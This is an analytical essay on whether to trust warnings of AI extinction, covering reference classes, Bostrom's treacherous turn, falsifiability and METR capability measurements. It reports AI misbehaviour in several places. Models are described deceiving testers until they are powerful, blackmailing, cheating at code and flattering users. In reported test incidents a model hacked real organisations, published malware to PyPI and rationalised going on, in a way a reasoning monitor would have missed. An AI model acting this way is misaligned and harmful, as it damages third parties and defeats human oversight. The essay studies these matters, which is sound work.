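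Several of these objections are about the harm a belief does, but a belief can make people arrogant and still be correct. MIRI's answer about megalomania doesn't help us decide whom to trust either, because it is advice to developers. The objections about experiments and about rewards for craziness matter more, because they describe how a group of clever people could come to agree on something false without encountering a fact that corrected them. MIRI more or less concedes the objection about experiments.

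MIRI also makes a general point, that "argument screens off evidence from authority". Suppose two people look like cranks. One predicts that UFOs will land in Greenland within a century and has no good argument, while the other predicts human-level AI within a century and has one. Once you have heard them both out, you no longer need to put much weight on how they look. Let *D* be the danger, *E* the argument for it, and *A* everything you know about the arguer, including their motives. The argument screens off the arguer if

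P(*D* given *E* and *A*) = P(*D* given *E*).

For example, a street full of people in coats is evidence of cold weather, but once you have read a thermometer, the coats add no information about the temperature.

The equation holds for someone who can assess the argument fully. Someone who can't has learned only that they failed to find a flaw, as happened on the doorstep, so for them the arguer's motives and record are still evidence. Cegłowski and MIRI can both be right, because he was talking about listeners who know they are easy to persuade, and MIRI was talking about listeners who can follow the argument to the end.

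MIRI also objects that people can use the outside view against true claims as easily as against false ones. You can call a man a clown whether he says that two and two make four or five, but you can show that his claim implies that zero equals one only if he says five. Similarly, if the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, listeners taking the outside view would have laughed, because hardly anyone in history could have said so truthfully.

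People who distrust anyone who expects to save a billion lives have a point, because nearly everyone who expects to do so is mistaken. A listener who dismisses them all will be wrong about Norman Borlaug but right about a great many others. That is sensible when a mistake does little harm. When the claim is that everyone may die, one wrong dismissal could do more harm than all the correct ones prevented, so the poor record of such people is a reason to consider the claim improbable but still investigate it.

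How AI risk advocates look is weak evidence for or against their claims. MIRI pointed out in its reply that some very respectable people, including Geoffrey Hinton, were already associated with AI risk. MIRI itself looks more eccentric. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* fondly calls it a loosely organised group of weird people, one of whom insists on wearing a sparkly top hat in public.

### Which predictions to count

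Taking the outside view of a forecast means choosing a reference class, a set of similar cases whose outcomes show what to expect. If the class is predictions that the world is about to end, every prediction whose date has passed was wrong.

Effective altruists have discussed a more careful version of this argument, aimed at the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 10% from AI and 0.1% from climate change. It compares three groups that predict disaster. Evangelicals who expect the end times rely on scripture, which has a poor record of predicting dates. Climate scientists rely on models with a good record. Of 17 models published between 1970 and about 2000, all projected warming and ten got the amount about right. AI researchers, the argument goes, are more like the evangelicals. Their forecasts have often failed, they have no comparable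 data, they expect a sudden break in history, and Christian ideas about the apocalypse have shaped their culture. The conclusion is that people should give their warnings less credence than Ord does and put climate change first, not that AI is safe.

The point about data is fair, but the others are weaker. AI researchers did make promises they couldn't keep. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that most people in the field were disappointed with its first 25 years, and in 1992 Japan ended its expensive Fifth Generation computer project, which had achieved little. But these researchers had promised success, and their failures are a reason to doubt anyone who gives a date for human-level AI. They don't show that AI would be safe if it came. Yudkowsky forecasts a sudden break, but many advocates expect gradual change. The resemblance to Christianity fits people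 who hope for superintelligence better than people who fear it.

The comparison with climate science is also uneven. Climate scientists earned their track record by predicting how much the planet would warm, not by predicting the collapse of civilisation, which hasn't happened. The equivalent for AI would be a forecast of how fast the technology improves, and some recent such forecasts have underestimated progress.

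Warnings about AI also belong to another class, expert warnings about powerful technologies and diseases, which has a much better record. Epidemiologists warned for years of a pandemic before Covid-19 killed millions of people. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) recounts how, just after the First World War, nearly every public thinker in the West began to fear that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Civilisation has survived so far, but they were right that weapons would become more powerful, and within thirty years physicists had built one that could destroy a city.

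Cegłowski himself opens his talk with a case from this class. In 1945, before the first atomic test, someone at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicists did the calculation, found a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead. They could have reached the same answer by noting that the world had never ended, but nobody would want them to have relied on that. Even good physicists can miscalculate. Nielsen (2026) recalls in *Which Future?* that the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

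People who group AI with prophecies of the end will expect nothing to happen, while those who group it with dangerous technologies will expect trouble, though probably not extinction. To choose between these groups, you need to know whether a superintelligence is more like a UFO or a bomb, and you can learn that only by looking at AI itself. The outside view therefore can't fully replace the inside view.

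Predictions of extinction are also peculiar because nobody could survive to record a correct one. Suppose there are a thousand planets, each with one prophet of extinction. If the prophets are right half the time, five hundred planets still have historians, and if they are right one time in a thousand, 999 do. In both cases, all the surviving historians write that such prophecies are always false.

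Some philosophers answer that a survivor should still suspect that prophets are usually wrong, because about twice as many planets would have survivors if that were true. After a hundred failed prophecies on each planet, the difference would be enormous. Philosophers disagree about how to count in such cases. But the difficulty applies only to predictions of extinction, since people could have recorded a correct prediction that a billion would die or that Christ would return on a particular day.

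### An AI that behaves well

A listener who turns to AI itself soon meets a difficulty that looks like one in theology. The philosopher of law John Danaher described it in 2015 in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. He sympathised with the case for AI risk and hoped to strengthen it by finding its faults.

The theological argument starts from suffering, such as that of a deer in a forest fire. Atheists say the deer's pain doesn't seem to serve any greater good, so it probably serves none, and a perfect God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems" to "probably". They argue that we know very little about what is good and how things are connected, so God may have reasons we couldn't understand.

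Danaher finds the same move in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book that did much to make concern about AI risk respectable. Bostrom argues that we could keep a new AI in a sealed simulation, test it many times and release it only if it behaved well, and still face disaster. An AI with bad goals might realise that people are testing it, and behave well until it is too powerful for them to stop. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". We therefore can't infer from an AI's good behaviour in tests that it is safe.

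This reasoning causes a problem in both cases. Critics say a sceptical theist who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree would have to be unsure whether to help, because for all he knows the suffering is necessary. Bostrom allows that a clever AI might also hide how capable it is. Danaher points out that a self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might then already be biding its time.

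Danaher thinks one could conclude that the treacherous turn is absurd, like David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and that people should go on trusting careful tests. Or one could conclude that Bostrom isn't worried enough, and that everyone should stop AI research at once and hope it is not too late. Danaher doesn't firmly choose, though he sees a reason to prefer the gloomier conclusion. We see an AI only in an artificial box, whereas God is supposed to have made everything, so everything we see is some evidence about him.

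The comparison shows that good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety the more capable the AI is. If a dangerous AI would pass a test as often as a safe one, passing is no evidence of safety, just as a warning is no evidence of danger when it comes from people who would give it whether or not the danger was real. But a dangerous AI that deceives clumsily will sometimes fail, so tests on today's models are informative. Engineers also have an advantage over theologians because they can copy an AI, change what it sees, rerun it a hundred times and examine what happens inside it.

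### Forecasts that nobody can refute

Barnett and colleagues argue that this difficulty makes Yudkowsky and Soares's theory impossible to refute, since good behaviour proves little and bad behaviour counts as confirmation. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations that its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and his co-authors reply that one could say this about anybody. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, but people eat the cookies unless they see some sign of a plot.

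Barnett and his co-authors also reject the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares do offer, saying it shows recognisably human vices rather than the alien motives that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts. The book's online appendix lists AI models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at programming, flattered users into delusion or, in one case, called itself "MechaHitler".

That reply is less reassuring than they suggest. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a person who became superintelligent might also be a disaster, simply because their preferences would differ from everyone else's. The cookie comparison is also imperfect. We trust a colleague partly because we have known many people and few of them were poisoners, but we have no such experience of minds more capable than our own.

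The same discussion produced two more replies. One is that a danger can follow logically from premises before anyone has seen it, so critics should say which premise is false. The other is that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable AIs, and that when researchers produce it in a laboratory, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Both replies are reasonable, but neither gives an outsider anything to check.

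Yudkowsky has argued that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the steps along the way. For example, you can be confident of losing to a chess grandmaster without predicting a single move. But that confidence comes from grandmasters' record of beating thousands of amateurs, and we have no such record for superintelligences.

It is therefore slightly unfair to call Yudkowsky and Soares's claim unfalsifiable. If someone built a superintelligence by present methods and people were still alive decades later, the claim would have been wrong. But we would find out too late, and the same applies to anyone who predicts that all will be well. A claim that is hard to test may still be true, but near certainty about it is hard to justify. Yudkowsky has put the chance that a superintelligence would kill us at 99.5%, and Soares puts it above 95%. An advocate who says 5% makes a claim that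 is just as hard to test but needs much less evidence.

Those two figures come from the journalist Sigal Samuel, who interviewed both men for a Vox essay, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. Samuel found extinction plausible when she read them, but she also found it plausible that AI is a normal technology like electricity when she read people who think so. It was strangely hard to hold both ideas in mind, which she compares to seeing the drawing that looks like a rabbit and then like a duck. She has a background in philosophy and usually finds it easy to compare two arguments, so she took the difficulty as a sign that these were worldviews. She defines a worldview as a set of assumptions, values, evidence and ways of reading the evidence that support one another so well that a faulty part is hard to see.

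Samuel describes many readers' experience well, but she applies the word "worldview" to both sides, so it can't count against only one of them. A Vox newsletter, *The philosophy to shrimp pipeline*, explains that she ends up favouring a different view altogether. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says more bluntly that the only question that matters about the book is whether its central claim is correct. Samuel herself advises picking each story apart, and the four premises make that possible. A reader can, for example, accept that AI will exceed human abilities and reject the premises that follow.

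### What people can now observe

When Cegłowski spoke in 2016, almost nobody could test any of the premises on a real AI. That has changed, though more for some premises than for others.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a longer assessment in September. All four happened during exercises in which a model has to find a secret on a fictional company's computer. The testers told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because an outside partner had set up the exercises wrongly.

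The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. When that failed, it found a free email service and used it to upload malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used a password leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

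Throughout, Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers tested this by rerunning the model from various points in the record and changing what it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the story so far were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic says the original model showed "biased reasoning", because it read the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and calls the other fault recklessness.

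These findings support the premise that present methods don't reliably give an AI the goals its makers want. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. One of its monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the worst incident because the reasoning led it to treat the incident as unreal. The basic problem is older than the AI risk movement. A reader of the essay by Barnett and his co-authors cites a 1998 paper in which researchers rewarded a program for steering a simulated bicycle towards a target but forgot to penalise it for steering away, so it rode in circles.

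But the incidents are not evidence of a plot. Anthropic found that the models pursued only the exercise, never worked together and never hid what they had done. One stopped its attack when it finally realised its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode. In a re-creation of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, while its successors did so about 30% of the time.

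Barnett and his co-authors could fairly call this the middle stage they predicted, in which people notice problems and correct them. An advocate could answer that people noticed months late, that 30% is still a lot, and that the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. As for the premise that an AI with the wrong goals could resist correction and prevail, the incidents are mildly reassuring about present models, but Bostrom's treacherous turn concerns AIs capable enough to wait until resistance would succeed.

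More measurements bear on the premise that AI will exceed human abilities than on the other premises. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original graph showed time horizons doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that models were still improving fast at skills that matter for AI research, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure.

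The models did worse at tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing METR's results as evidence that AI will soon replace much of the workforce, when the original graph was about software engineering.

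One of Cegłowski's own arguments now looks weak. He said that AI could not improve itself in the way the AI risk story required, because researchers made progress by training simple networks on more data, and the networks contained nothing for an AI to adjust. MIRI replied that this might not be true. In November 2026, after examining Anthropic from the inside, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase.

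Outsiders can't check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. So even specialists at other companies have to decide whether to trust METR, much as the public has to decide whether to trust those specialists.

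| Premise | What people have observed | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| AI will exceed human abilities | Rapid gains on tasks with checkable answers, weaker results on judgment | Whether the gains extend to judgment and to nearly every field |
| Great intelligence does not by itself bring good goals | A very capable model acted recklessly, and more alignment training reduced its biased reasoning in tests on later models | Whether a far more intelligent mind would discover what is right and act on it |
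| Present methods do not reliably give an AI the goals its makers want | Serious failures that tests before release had missed | Whether such failures become rarer or more dangerous as AI improves |
| An AI with the wrong goals could resist correction and prevail | No concealment or coordination in the four incidents | Whether a superintelligence would resist, and whether it would win |

The first and third premises are increasingly testable. The fourth, the premise that turns a faulty product into a catastrophe, has the least evidence for or against it. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) is right to call its questions unsettled.

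### Testing a witness

An outsider who can't settle these questions can still test the people who offer answers.

One test is whether people without the alleged motive agree. Believers in God have called for caution about AI, and so have scientists with full careers behind them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about the book of that name, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares and that "the least I can do is update". He was not simply a follower of theirs, since he was about to debate Soares in public on whether intelligence and goals are independent.

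Agreement is weaker evidence when it isn't independent, as when ten people have all read the same essay. Outsiders should also look at exactly what people agree about. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, describes a thriving field of AI safety researchers. Many of them share MIRI's basic worry, while plenty of others do not share its whole view. By this test, concern about AI is well supported, but near certainty of extinction is not.

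An outsider can also ask what evidence would change the advocate's mind. MIRI ended its reply to Cegłowski with five propositions, and said it would be much more sympathetic to him if it stopped believing any of them:

- An AI can grow in power without growing in benevolence.
- Other things being equal, more computing ability brings more power.
- An AI could use that ability to improve itself, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.
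- Companies have strong economic reasons to build AIs that pursue a goal on their own.
- It is easier to build a general problem-solver without empathy than with it.

This is a good list because a sceptic can pick one item and attack it. The item on self-improvement even includes a rough number, and Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) shows how to weigh evidence on it. He writes that METR's findings about Anthropic strongly increased his expectation that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately increased his expectation that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow progress, since researchers need computers to run their experiments. Someone who mainly needed the danger to be real would have little reason to separate the two questions.

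A record of changing one's mind is better evidence than a promise to do so. Yudkowsky publicly abandoned his first major project, but that was more than twenty years ago. According to Asterisk's review, roughly the first two-thirds of the 2025 book is the basic story that he and others worked out mostly between 2005 and 2008. The story may have lasted because it was right, but its persistence still looks odd in a field that has changed so much.

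*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) is a better example. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March the leading model had reached about 12 hours, and she said her forecast already looked much too low. Cotra and Davidson both came to expect faster progress. An outsider might be more impressed by an advocate who moved the other way, as Carlsmith did when he granted that small errors in an AI's values may matter less than Yudkowsky thinks.

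Lawyers give extra weight to a statement against the speaker's own interest, and some warnings about AI seem to qualify. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport reports that several Anthropic employees said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He answers that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can build a superintelligence, and he doesn't dispute the employees' motives.

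These employees may not have been speaking against their interest, because saying that a company's product might end the world also implies that the product is very powerful. Religion News Service quotes Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, critics of the industry, who write that nearly all "AI Doomers" think developing AI is good on balance, and that many have "built their careers" on it. That description fits people inside the companies better than it fits MIRI. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve the problem. Charities don't usually raise money by saying their cause is hopeless. But when Alexander was giving out grants for AI safety and asked MIRI what it had that its more polished rivals lacked, the answer was "moral clarity", so even hopelessness may appeal to donors.

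Anthropic's publications show how to apply this test within a single company. In July it described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, but in September, shortly before it sold shares to the public, it withdrew that description and said its models had been misaligned. It had little to gain from the correction. When METR investigated how fast the company was progressing, Anthropic removed evidence that might have helped its competitors. An outsider has more reason to believe the admission than to assume the missing evidence would support METR's estimate.
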